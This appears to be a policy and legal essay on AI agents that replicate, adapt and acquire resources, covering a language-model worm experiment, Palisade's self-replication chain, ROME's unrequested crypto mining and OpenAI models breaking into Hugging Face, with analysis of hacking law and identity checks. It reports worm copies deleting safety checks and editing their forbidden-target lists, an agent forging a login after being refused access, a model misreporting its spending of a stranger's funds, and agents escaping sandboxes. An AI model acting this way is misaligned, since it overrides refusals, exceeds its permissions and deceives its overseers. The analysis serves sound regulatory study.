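The machines in Anthropic's worm experiment required no login. An office network is harder to spread through because almost every computer has a different weakness, and ordinary worms exploit only the weaknesses their creators chose in advance. WannaCry, which hit hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, couldn't infect machines whose owners had installed the right update. In June 2026, Guan and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Toronto, reported on a worm that uses a language model to examine each machine and work out how to break in.

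### Seven days on a deliberately vulnerable network

The researchers built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, office computers and small connected devices, and planted at least one weakness on every machine. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model (one that anyone can download) from 2025, small enough to run on a single graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. In each of 15 runs, the team started one copy of the worm and left it alone for seven days.

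On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator-level control of 23.1 of the 33 machines (70%) and copied itself to 20.4. The copies made further copies, for up to seven generations. Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but that figure is the 23.1 machines divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities it found.

Individual attempts to break in succeeded only 44% of the time. The worm broke into one machine in all 15 attempts, but into another in only 1 of 54. In most of the failures, it had picked a suitable attack and then written faulty code for it. It made up for failures by trying again, and when one copy gave up on a machine, another could try later with a new plan.

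Three of the machines had vulnerabilities that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm could look up published information about them while it ran, and it gained full control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts. A safety test at the time of the model's release could not have included these attacks.

The results are weak evidence of how far the worm would get in a real company. Every machine on the test network had a weakness and could reach every other machine, and none ran antivirus or other defensive software. The researchers also left out features that would hide the worm. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, so a company watching for it would have had time to react.

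The main runs also didn't test whether the worm could run on stolen computing power. The team had 30 GPUs for 15 simultaneous runs, so the copies sent their requests to those shared GPUs instead of running the model on the machines they had taken over. In a separate test, the team gave the worm administrator access to machines with GPUs, and it set up a working model and a new copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

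The number of copies grew roughly in a straight line and then slowed, instead of growing exponentially as Segerie expected of self-supporting agents. This may be because more and more copies had to share the same pool of chips. A worm that captured chips as it spread might grow faster.

An accident gave a better idea of how hard such a worm is to remove. In one run, which they excluded from the results, the researchers mistakenly packaged the network's administrator passwords with the worm, and it spread quickly. After 80 hours they shut down every copy they could find but missed one, which still had the passwords and spread through the network again. They missed it even though they had built both the worm and the network, which gave them a big advantage over an ordinary company's security staff.

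### Palisade's chain of copies

A month earlier, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, had tested the part that Guan and colleagues simplified. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the team told agents to break into a server, copy a complete model and its scaffolding onto it, and get the copy to answer questions.

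The most successful open-weight model tested, with 27 billion parameters, managed this in 16 of the 48 runs in which it didn't refuse the task. A larger and slightly older model, with 122 billion parameters, managed it in 9 of 47 such runs and refused in another 77.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, at 81%. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, managed 6%. Neither Claude model could reach its own weights, so both installed the 122-billion-parameter model instead. A law against systems that copy themselves would arguably not apply to what Claude did, even though it left a working agent on a server it had broken into. In some runs, agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from their own machine, which nobody had suggested. A lawyer could argue that downloading a public file isn't copying oneself either.

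In the longest test, the researchers started the 27-billion-parameter model on a server in Canada with a single instruction. It copied itself to a server in the United States. That copy broke into a server in Finland, and the copy there broke into one in India. Each server had a different weakness. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human stepped in until the researchers ended it.

This was one successful demonstration. Two other models given a similar chain to continue produced a working copy in only 3 of 48 runs. In the successful chain, each copy made just one more, so the researchers showed that replication could continue but not that the number of active attackers would grow. They also gave the agent each target's address, used servers with a single easy weakness, and made sure each had a suitable GPU. Air and colleagues think that finding such servers is probably the main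 obstacle for an agent on the open internet.

Neither experiment showed a growing population that ran entirely on captured machines. Guan and colleagues' worm spread widely but relied on the researchers' chips. Palisade's agents took their own model with them but spread in a single line, from one machine to the next.

Air and colleagues note that Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026.

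### A coding agent that retrained its own model

The worm and Palisade's agents kept the same model throughout. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes a coding agent that replaced its own model. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cybersecurity risks, released the paper on 16 September 2026.

Irregular used the same open-weight model to run a coding agent and an application that translated plain English into an invented query language. The application got every test question wrong. Irregular told the agent that users were receiving incorrect answers and asked it to fix the problem. The agent decided that the model was at fault and, although nobody had asked it to train anything, trained the model further and replaced the old version with the new one. This changed both the application and every future copy of the agent.

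Agents were more likely to propose retraining when training tools and the weights were available, and less likely when the application's code offered an obvious fix. The more capable models proposed it without a hint, but completed it less reliably. Irregular also showed that this kind of retraining could remove a refusal the model had learned, or make it memorise sensitive information and later repeat it.

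While carrying out a routine repair, the agent changed itself more deeply than the worm did. It used tools that Irregular had given it, on a system that Irregular owned, and it didn't spread, hide or break into anything.

### Four grades of adaptation

METR's definition of ARA requires an agent to recognise a failing strategy and change it, but it doesn't specify how big the change must be. The experiments suggest four grades:

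| Grade | What the agent does | In the experiments | In ordinary software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrying | Repeats a failed attempt, perhaps with small changes | The worm attacked one machine 54 times before and after its only success | An email program resends a message |
| Changing strategy | Drops a failing approach for a different one | The worm gave up on one suspected weakness and looked for another | A coding agent tries a different fix when a test fails |
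| Using new information | Acts on facts that became public after its model's training | The worm exploited vulnerabilities from April and May 2026 | An assistant looks up today's train times |
| Altering itself | Changes its own code or model | Irregular's agent retrained its model | A coding agent improves its own scaffolding |

The worm sometimes reached the last grade too. Without being told to, some copies removed a machine from the list of forbidden targets in their own code so that they could attack it. Others deleted a safety check that was stopping new copies from starting. The worm stayed inside the test network because the researchers had put the key controls outside the machines it could take over.

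*The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) has a similar three-level ranking of changes, ordered by how permanent they are and how much computing they take. At the lowest level, an agent writes down a lesson from a failure and reads it the next time it faces a similar task. The ranking is useful to engineers, but it doesn't show how dangerous a change is. The worm took over most of its machines by retrying and changing strategy, without altering its code or its model, while Irregular's agent made a lasting change to its model but didn't attack anyone.

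### What a regulator could test

A test for retrying would be pointless, since almost any program can repeat a step.

A regulator could test whether an agent changes strategy by blocking the obvious route to a goal and seeing whether it finds another. The result would depend on the scaffolding as much as on the model. Guan and colleagues found that their small model kept returning to hopeless approaches, so they wrote software that forced it to move on. A regulator that cleared the weights on their own could therefore miss an ability that anyone could later add with similar software.

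Ordinary agents would also pass this test. In Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, an agent assigned to fetch a document from a company's internal website was refused access, so it forged an administrator's login. Its instructions didn't mention hacking and gave only common advice, such as to be creative and to handle errors. Developers give this advice so that agents will find another way when something fails.

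Whether an agent can use new information is easier to test objectively. The regulator can pick facts that became public after the model's training ended and check whether the agent can act on them. The worm passes this test, but any assistant with a search engine would pass it too.

An agent's changes to itself leave the clearest evidence. An inspector can fingerprint the agent's code and weights by calculating a hash, a short string of characters, for each file. If even one character or number in a file changes, so does its hash. The inspector has to do this from outside the agent. Because copies of the worm could edit the code that wrote their logs, Guan and colleagues also checked each machine directly.

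A rule based on this test would cover much lawful work. The agent in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) edited its own code and raised its score on a set of programming problems from 17% to 53%. In *Recursive Self Improvement for Coding Agents*, Cline, a company that makes coding tools, used a single prompt to start a 17-hour run in which agents improved its own product. Agents can now change a model without training it. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code wrote new abilities directly into a small model's weights. The agent in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) rewrote its own weights and then completed more tasks in fewer steps.

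A hash would also miss some important adaptation. The small models in Anthropic's study of household devices did much better after earlier copies left them notes, even though their weights didn't change. But if an agent rents its model from a company, the company can update the model and change the hash without the agent doing anything.

A regulator could try to exclude trivial changes by counting only those that make the agent more capable. This would rule out many attempts, such as those in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), where three large open-weight models tried to improve their own agent software and produced only empty or broken changes. But it would also exclude the worm's most worrying edits, such as deleting the safety check, which removed an obstacle without adding any skill.

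Ordinary coding agents can therefore reach all four grades, and more of them will reach the highest as they improve. *Hyperagents* (2026) explains that changing its own software is a coding task for a coding agent, so an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at changing itself. A law that used adaptation alone as its threshold would cover much of the software industry.

### Adaptation after a refusal

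A narrower rule could look at what the agent was adapting to. When a coding agent tries a new fix because a test failed, it is solving a problem in its own work. When an agent forges a login after being refused access, it is overriding somebody's decision. A statute might put the distinction like this:

> An AI agent crosses the line if someone with the right to deny it access or stop it does so, and the agent then pursues the same goal another way without that person's permission.

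A password or a list of forbidden machines would count as a refusal. If the worm were released on a real company's network, it would cross this line many times in a week. Palisade's agents wouldn't cross it, because the researchers controlled the servers and had told the agents to break in. By the same reasoning, neither would agents that security firms use to test their clients' defences. Irregular's coding agent wouldn't cross it either, since nobody had refused it anything.

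As a separate control for that case, Irregular recommends that operators decide in advance whether an agent may change the model, and that they evaluate and approve the new version before anyone uses it. A law could require companies that run agents to do this, but it would have no effect on a worm whose operator has disappeared.

AISI already measures something close to adaptation after a refusal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI counted how often models took prohibited or out-of-scope actions to reach their goal in cybersecurity tests. Every model did so at least sometimes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried it in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. A limit of zero would have banned leading commercial models, so the law would have to set a maximum rate above zero.

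It would also have to specify the number of runs. A model that breaks the rules in 7.8% of runs has a 44% chance of never breaking them in 10 runs, but less than a 2% chance of never breaking them in 50. Developers who could choose the number would therefore have a good reason to choose 10.

The draft rule also misses cases where nobody has refused. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model ran out of funds during a coding task. It spent test cryptocurrency, which programmers use in place of real money, from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report. Nobody had asked the wallet's owner, so there was no refusal to get round. To cover this case, the rule would need to include taking other people's resources without their agreement, which would bring resource acquisition back into the threshold.

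These tests are themselves risky, because the regulator has to give an agent an environment to break out of. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, describes tests in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta compromised real computer systems. Anthropic said a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the test machines open to the internet, although the models had been told they had no internet access.

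### A worm with no income

The worm had no wallet, no customers and no way of earning money. It didn't need any, because it had no bills.

Each run had an average of two GPUs from the shared pool for seven days, or 336 hours of GPU time. Air and colleagues put the rent of one suitable chip at $1 to $2 an hour, so a run would have cost roughly $340 to $670. Sami, the OpenLife agent that earned $50 from its one paid job, couldn't have afforded it. In a real attack, the owners of the captured machines would pay, so Guan and colleagues put the attacker's cost for each additional machine at zero. That figure is based on the worm's design, not on the main runs, in which the researchers supplied the chips.

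Agents that pay their own costs can grow in number only if a copy's lifetime profit exceeds the cost of starting another. The worm earns nothing and pays nothing to start a copy, so it fails this condition, yet one copy became about 20 in a week. Adaptation directly raises the number of machines each copy can take over before somebody removes it.

A self-funding test adds nothing here, as with the hijacked TV boxes. The worm would meet the draft test from its first break-in, which is already a crime in most countries.

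The worm depends on GPUs, and only 5 of the 33 machines on the test network were meant to have them. Copies on the other 28 are designed to send their requests to those 5. If defenders disconnected the GPU machines, the remaining copies would have no model to use unless they could reach one elsewhere. A company could therefore start by monitoring its GPUs, since it probably has few.

The worm could get round this by stealing passwords for commercial AI services and running on a model in somebody else's data centre. Guan and colleagues deliberately didn't allow this, but they expect a future worm could do it. The account's owner would then get the bill and might notice it, and the AI company could cut the worm off.

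## The agent that mined cryptocurrency, and what criminal law already covers

Guan and colleagues designed their worm to take over other people's machines. In another case, developers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an agent had started mining cryptocurrency on their own chips during training, without being asked.

Mining means doing calculations that help secure a cryptocurrency's records, in return for newly issued coins. It turns computing power into money without a customer, an employer or a bank, so it is an obvious way for an agent to acquire resources. Mining on someone else's computers without permission is called cryptojacking. Criminal law already covers people who do it on purpose, but it is less clear what the law covers when nobody intended the mining.

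### How the developers traced the mining to an agent

In the technical report *Let It Flow* (2025), a joint team of developers describes how it built ROME, an agent for coding and similar work. ROME's model has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active at any time, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026).

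Part of the training was reinforcement learning. The agent attempted tasks in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it could write and run code. Software scored each attempt, and the training system adjusted the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations by the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder. But the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals over several runs, so the team compared the alert times with the training logs. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed the agent starting the steps that led to it.

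In the most striking case, the agent opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside computer, which could have let someone get around the firewall. The team also found that GPUs meant for training were mining cryptocurrency. The agent's instructions didn't mention either activity, and its tasks didn't require them. The team called them "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL [reinforcement learning] optimization".

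Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the developers then tightened the agent's restrictions and changed its training. They created tasks with hidden security traps, along with example solutions that avoided the traps.

### Motive, proceeds and other explanations

The Block took "instrumental" to mean that the agent had apparently decided more computing power and money would help it finish its tasks. The team's account supports much less, since it doesn't identify the task or quote any reasoning by the agent. Cryptocurrency wouldn't help a program pass its tests, and mining took GPUs away from training. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that raises the score, but the team doesn't show that mining raised it. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* says the trigger is unclear and suggests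 that the agent's training data may have included material about mining.

The account also omits the amount mined and the wallet address. A miner has to supply an address to receive the coins, so the address would be the best clue to what happened. If the agent generated its own wallet, the key may have disappeared with the sandbox, in which case nobody can spend the coins. If the address belonged to a stranger, somebody else probably wrote the mining program. Knowing who owned the computer at the other end of the remote connection would help in the same way, but the team doesn't name the owner.

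The mining could plausibly have come from somebody else's program. The developers drew practice tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories, and criminals sometimes hide mining software in public code. If the agent installed such code, or obeyed a malicious instruction hidden in a file, it would set off the firewall exactly when it was running tools. The team rejected its first theory of an ordinary break-in but doesn't say whether it checked for either of these possibilities. An employee mining on the side would fit the timing less well.

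The agent may not have been ROME. The team describes the incident in its section on preparing training data. To prepare that data, it used several models to produce examples for ROME to learn from. But the team also attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning.

The incident attracted little attention until March 2026, when Alexander Long, the head of the AI company Pluralis, posted the passage on X. Neither Alibaba nor the lead author, Weixun Wang, immediately answered The Block's questions. The passage is reasonable evidence that an agent's activity can lead to mining that its developers didn't request, but weak evidence that an agent set out to make money.

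### The laws applied to ROME

If the team's reading is right, and the same thing happened at a company in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union, four laws would be the most relevant. The EU directive requires member states to have matching offences, rather than applying to offenders directly.

| Law | What the offender does | What the offender intends or knows |
|---|---|---|
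| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) | Enters a computer without authorization, or goes beyond the access allowed, and then, for example, obtains information or commits fraud | Intends the access, or for the fraud offence acts knowingly and with intent to defraud |
| US wire fraud statute | Uses electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property by deception | Intends to defraud |
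| UK Computer Misuse Act 1990 | Makes a computer do something in order to gain access to data or programs, or acts in a way that may impair a computer | Knows that the access or act is unauthorised |
| EU Directive 2013/40 | Gets past a security measure to enter a system, or seriously disrupts one | Acts intentionally and "without right" |

**Who acted?** All four laws apply to persons, and an agent isn't one, so the possible defendants are the company and the people who built and ran the agent. They started the program but didn't choose to mine cryptocurrency.

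By the team's account, no human intended the mining. The CFAA would require the developers to have intended the access, and they did intend the agent to use the GPUs, but for training. The UK Act would require them to have known that something unauthorised was happening, and the main EU offences require intention. Wire fraud fits worst because, as far as the team reports, the mining didn't depend on deceiving anyone.

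**Was the access unauthorised?** The developers had put the agent on the machines. Under the UK Act, access is authorised if someone entitled to control it consents, and the EU directive similarly requires permission from the owner or another right holder. US law is similar. Recent precedent has narrowed the CFAA, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by using permitted parts for a bad purpose. Even if a court treated the agent like an employee, mining on GPUs it was allowed to use would probably only be misuse of permitted access. Probing the internal network from inside a sandbox looks more like entering somewhere off limits.

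If the developers had rented the GPUs from an unrelated cloud company that banned mining, the mining would have broken their contract, but after *Van Buren* that breach alone probably wouldn't have been a crime.

The CFAA also has two thresholds that bear on the choice between counting copies and measuring resources. Its fraud offence excludes cases where the offender obtained only computer use worth $5,000 or less in a year. At a rent of $1 to $2 an hour per GPU, one GPU would take three and a half to seven months to reach that value, while 100 GPUs would take a day or two. Under the second threshold, damaging at least ten computers within a year can turn an otherwise minor damage offence into a felony. The EU directive also requires higher maximum sentences when an attack made with certain tools affects a "significant number" of systems.

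Existing law therefore does include a count, but it is of the victims' machines rather than the attacker's copies, and it is mostly used to decide how serious a crime is. The agent on 20 stolen office computers would exceed the limit of ten. The dollar limit works less well for small devices. In a network of two million hijacked TV boxes, each box provides computing power worth only about 35 cents a year, so a prosecutor relying on the fraud offence would have to persuade a court to combine the value from all the boxes. The break-ins would be easier to charge.

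### Charles Parks and stolen computing power

The law is much clearer when a person sets out to steal. Between January and August 2021, Charles Parks III obtained more than $3.5 million worth of computing from two cloud providers and used it to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York: *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*).

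Parks opened many accounts under different names, companies and email addresses. To get more computing power, Parks told one provider that it was for an online training company that would serve 10,000 students at once, but neither the company nor the students existed. When the providers asked about suspicious usage and unpaid bills, Parks deflected their questions. Parks then moved the proceeds through cryptocurrency exchanges, a digital art marketplace, a payment company and ordinary bank accounts.

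Prosecutors charged Parks with wire fraud, money laundering and unlawful monetary transactions. In December 2024 he pleaded guilty to wire fraud, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years, according to the office's earlier announcement, *Nebraska Man Pleads Guilty in Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Case*. In August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz, with restitution to the victims to be decided later.

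The charges didn't include hacking, because the providers had given Parks access. The crime was lying to them to get it. An agent that rented GPUs by inventing a customer and a business plan would be doing much the same thing.

Each dollar of computing produced less than 29 cents of cryptocurrency. The scheme made money only because somebody else paid for the computing, so an agent that honestly rented GPUs at those prices could not have supported itself by mining. Ether, one of the coins Parks mined, was one of the main uses for GPUs in mining until 2022, when it could no longer be mined.

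Parks automated most of the work, boasting in a video of spending ten days on "a really nice crypto script" and then not working for the rest of the year. Nobody treated the script as the offender. An agent that could also open the accounts and answer the providers' questions would have left Parks with even less to do, but the crime would have been the same. Under US law, a person who wilfully causes someone else to carry out a criminal act is liable as if they had done it personally. English law has a similar rule for people who act through an innocent agent, such as a child who delivers a parcel without knowing it contains drugs.

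Criminals can also steal access to a paid model. AI companies issue each customer a key, a string of characters that a program sends with its requests. Anyone who copies the key can use the model at the customer's expense. Someone who does this deliberately probably breaks the CFAA and, by posing as the customer, may also commit wire fraud. In the UK, the Fraud Act 2006 covers false statements made to machines and dishonestly obtaining services. Under the EU directive, using a stolen key would normally count as getting past a security measure. Microsoft relied on the CFAA, among other laws, when it sued a group in December 2024 over stolen keys to its Azure OpenAI service.

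A person who releases a worm can also be guilty without choosing its victims, because the UK Act doesn't require the intention to concern any particular computer. In the US, Robert Morris released a self-replicating program in 1988 that spread across university, government and military computers. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, note that an appeals court upheld Morris's CFAA conviction even though the program did its damage without further direction. They add that in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers.

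Intent is harder to prove when the instructions are vague. If a sponsor tells an agent only to make money and the agent lies to a cloud provider, prosecutors would have to show that the sponsor meant it to defraud someone. They might use circumstantial evidence, such as evidence that an operator deleted the Automaton's rule against breaking into other systems before starting it.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the problem of intent

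In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into machines that clearly belonged to someone else. According to Cohen and colleagues, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, in a sandbox with one indirect link to the outside. On 9 July the models found a weakness in that link and reached the internet. Two days later they broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they carried out about 17,000 actions in under two days.

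The access was unauthorised, and a human who did the same would probably have broken the law, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya observes in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*. But nobody at OpenAI had told the models to attack Hugging Face. In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, Sokhansanj (2026) traces the problem to hacking law's assumption that a human intended the break-in.

Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, finds that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) may be too narrow for this kind of case, although the legal news site Above the Law calls it "infamously broad". Leonard Bailey, who used to head the US Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he wouldn't look to a CFAA charge under the present statute. The department's guidance requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the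 access unauthorised.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports of the breach, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. The comparison is a good argument that the conduct was serious, but it doesn't supply the missing intent, because it replaces a program with a person who could have intended the breach.

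Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on cybersecurity and AI, argued instead that only the first company to have such an accident could plausibly say it didn't know, because after several incidents, a company that runs a similar test knows what may happen. AISI's tests partly support this, since every model sometimes took prohibited actions. But most of those actions aren't break-ins at an unrelated company, and knowing that a break-in might happen is different from intending it.

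Cohen and colleagues see a way around the problem in a CFAA clause on recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. They argue that running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some route to the internet could be reckless. But the clause covers someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization and then "recklessly causes damage", so recklessness about the access isn't enough. Similarly, under the UK offence of impairing a computer, a person can be reckless about the impairment but must know that the act is unauthorised.

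The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite don't quite cover OpenAI's case, because OpenAI didn't intend its models to enter Hugging Face. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, and the court held that the prosecution didn't also have to prove he intended the damage. In a civil case, a court allowed a claim against Porsche to proceed over a software update that had unintentionally damaged a car, but Porsche had meant to send the update.

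Courts may soon have to deal with liability for autonomous AI. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that OpenAI is being sued over its agents' attacks and that Anthropic has warned that such liability remains an open question. The question also affects Anthropic, because its own models broke into three organisations' systems during tests.

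### Recklessness, negligence or strict liability

If lawmakers want to cover break-ins that nobody intended, they have to decide how much fault to require. They could require recklessness, or only negligence, which means taking less care than a reasonable developer would have. They could also impose strict liability, which requires no fault.

Suppose a developer plans to test an agent that has a 5% chance of causing $1 million of damage to a stranger, and $20,000 of monitoring would prevent it. The expected damage is $50,000, so a reasonable developer would pay for the monitoring, and one who doesn't is negligent. The developer is reckless only if it knew about the danger. If the chance is 1%, the expected damage is $10,000, and skipping the monitoring may be reasonable. If it is, a victim who loses $1 million gets nothing under a negligence rule, but strict liability would make the developer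 pay.

Recklessness is the easiest of the three to justify as grounds for prison, because it limits punishment to people who consciously took the risk. It would probably excuse ROME's developers for the first alerts, which they took for a normal security incident. Once they had traced the traffic to an agent, carrying on with the same set-up would have been much harder to defend. But a company can avoid knowing about a risk by not looking for it. OpenAI, for example, wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their reasons for every decision about safeguards, since a documented risk assessment can be an effective defence. The advice is sensible, but good records could also protect a company whose containment is poor.

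Negligence would cover a company that should have looked but didn't. The legal experts in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* say it is also the most likely basis for civil claims under existing law, and they expect more incidents to make it easier to argue that a breach was foreseeable. Negligence is a harsher basis for criminal punishment, because an engineer could go to prison for an honest mistake that looks obvious only in hindsight.

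Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, gives the main terms of the bill, called the AI Agent Accountability Act. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of hacking.

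By late 2026, almost any developer of a strong coding agent should know that it can hack. Most cases against developers would therefore depend on what counts as a reasonable safeguard. A company that keeps its model on its own servers might need monitoring and a tightly closed sandbox. A developer that publishes its weights can't monitor anyone, and users can train the safeguards away, so a court might find that none of the available safeguards was reasonable, or that a fairly weak one was. The bill would do little about ROME's mining, since the developers lost only their own computing time.

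Strict liability would spare victims from having to prove what went wrong inside a company whose logs they can't see. It would also give developers a reason to buy insurance and to take precautions that courts haven't yet considered. Many legal systems already hold keepers of dangerous animals strictly liable. But it would make safety testing more expensive, because testing whether an agent can do something harmful sometimes risks causing that harm. It would be especially harsh on someone who published a model years before a stranger turned it into a worm. A more workable version would apply only to whoever runs the agent, and would only require them to pay compensation. Prison would be reserved for people who were at least reckless.

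### No defendant, or no crime

These standards don't help if nobody can identify the person responsible. Deliberately releasing the agent that runs on 20 stolen office computers breaks hacking law in all three jurisdictions, but prosecutors would still need to find out who released it. Attribution took time even when the developer was a well-known company. OpenAI's agents appear to have been loose for about a week before anyone established where they came from, according to Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker*. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into didn't notice until Anthropic reviewed its own records. A lone sponsor has less reason to come forward, and convicting one wouldn't by itself stop the copies.

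Lawmakers could adapt a provision of the EU directive for cases where the company is known but no individual intended the break-in. Member states must be able to hold a company liable if poor supervision by its managers allowed someone under its authority to commit one of the offences for its benefit. An agent isn't "someone", and ROME's mining didn't benefit the company, but a legislature could extend the rule to AI systems under a company's control and drop the benefit requirement. A smaller gap is that the directive defines illegal access as requiring the offender to get past a security measure, so entering a TV box with no login might not qualify, although member states can make their own laws stricter.

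Criminal law is least useful when an agent acquires resources lawfully. An agent that sells essays, collects tips or profits from a rise in its token doesn't necessarily commit a crime, however much it accumulates and whoever legally owns the money. A lone agent with as much money as the original Spore.fun agent could rent servers from several companies under truthful contracts, and hacking law wouldn't apply until one of its copies broke into something. A self-funding threshold could apply earlier, while the agent was still paying its bills.

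## Identity checks on money and computing power

An agent that pays its bills has to deal with companies, some of which are legally required to identify their customers. Governments introduced most of these know-your-customer (KYC) checks to catch money launderers and people evading sanctions. They could still stop an agent with no human sponsor by requiring proof of a real person, and if an agent does have a sponsor, the records could lead the police to them.

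If the agent that costs $24 a day to run now earns $30 a day, it takes in $900 over 30 days and spends $720, including $450 on inference and $120 on its server. The number of firms that must check its identity depends on how it moves its money.

| Point on the route | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Must ask | Must ask |
| Card network | Need not ask, because the banks must | Need not ask, because the banks must |
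| Cryptocurrency exchange | Must have procedures for checking customers, with fuller duties above $3,000 | Must ask, and must send names with transfers of any size |
| Stablecoin issuer | Must ask customers who deal with it directly | Must ask customers who deal with it directly |
| Self-custody wallet | Has no company to do the asking | Has no company to do the asking |
| Cloud company | May ask, and may need to know where big customers have their headquarters | May ask |
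| GPU marketplace | May ask | May ask |

### Banks, card networks and exchanges

If a client pays by bank transfer, somebody must have opened the account that receives the money. A US bank must first collect a name, a date of birth, an address and an identification number, and check them well enough to form a reasonable belief that it knows the customer. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), a proposal from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network and four banking regulators, would give stablecoin issuers similar duties. If an individual opens an account for a group that isn't a legal person, such as a civic club, the proposal treats that individual as the customer. By the same reasoning, a person who opened an account for an AI agent would be the customer.

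A company could hold the account instead. A memberless company of the kind Bayern describes has a date of formation and could get a taxpayer number. But under the proposal a company must also give a physical address, which can't be a post office box or a virtual office. A separate US rule requires banks to identify at least one individual who controls a company customer, and a company controlled entirely by software couldn't truthfully name anyone.

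Card networks such as Visa deal with banks, not with shoppers or sellers. The shopper's bank identifies the shopper, and the bank that collects the seller's card payments identifies the seller. An AI agent can therefore accept card payments only through an account that a person or company has opened.

An exchange, which swaps ordinary money for cryptocurrency, has lighter duties in the US because regulators generally treat it as a money transmitter. According to FinCEN, a money transmitter does not need a formal customer identification programme but must have procedures for verifying customers. It must also collect identifying information for transfers over $3,000. The agent's largest monthly bill is $450, well below that threshold, and many hosts charge by the hour.

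In 2020, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed lowering the $3,000 threshold to $250 for some cross-border transfers. The proposal would also have applied to cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. It would have covered the agent's inference bill if the provider was abroad, but not its $120 server bill. The agencies withdrew the proposal, effective 9 November, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026).

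The Treasury is also considering easing anti-money-laundering rules for banks by raising reporting thresholds and giving more weight to how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). Giving weight to long relationships makes sense for a family with a 20-year-old account, but it would also favour an agent whose sponsor opened an account years ago and then lost interest.

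### Stablecoins and the wallet

If the client sends stablecoins straight to the agent's self-custody wallet, and the agent sends some on to its host, no bank, card network or exchange takes part. The stablecoin's issuer is involved only through a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that records which wallet holds which coins.

The GENIUS Act, a US law of 2025, makes issuers of payment stablecoins identify their account holders. The June 2026 proposal defines an account as a "formal relationship" with the issuer. Holding the issuer's coins doesn't create one, and neither does a transfer that involves the issuer only through its smart contract. The agent would become a customer if it redeemed its coins with the issuer for dollars, but it doesn't need to if its host accepts the coins.

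FinCEN and the other regulators say a wider duty would require issuers to identify users all over the world, which they call "nearly impossible" and a threat to the industry. They have a point, because a smart contract handles wallet addresses and amounts, not names. But the exemption covers every step by which money moves from the agent's client to its host.

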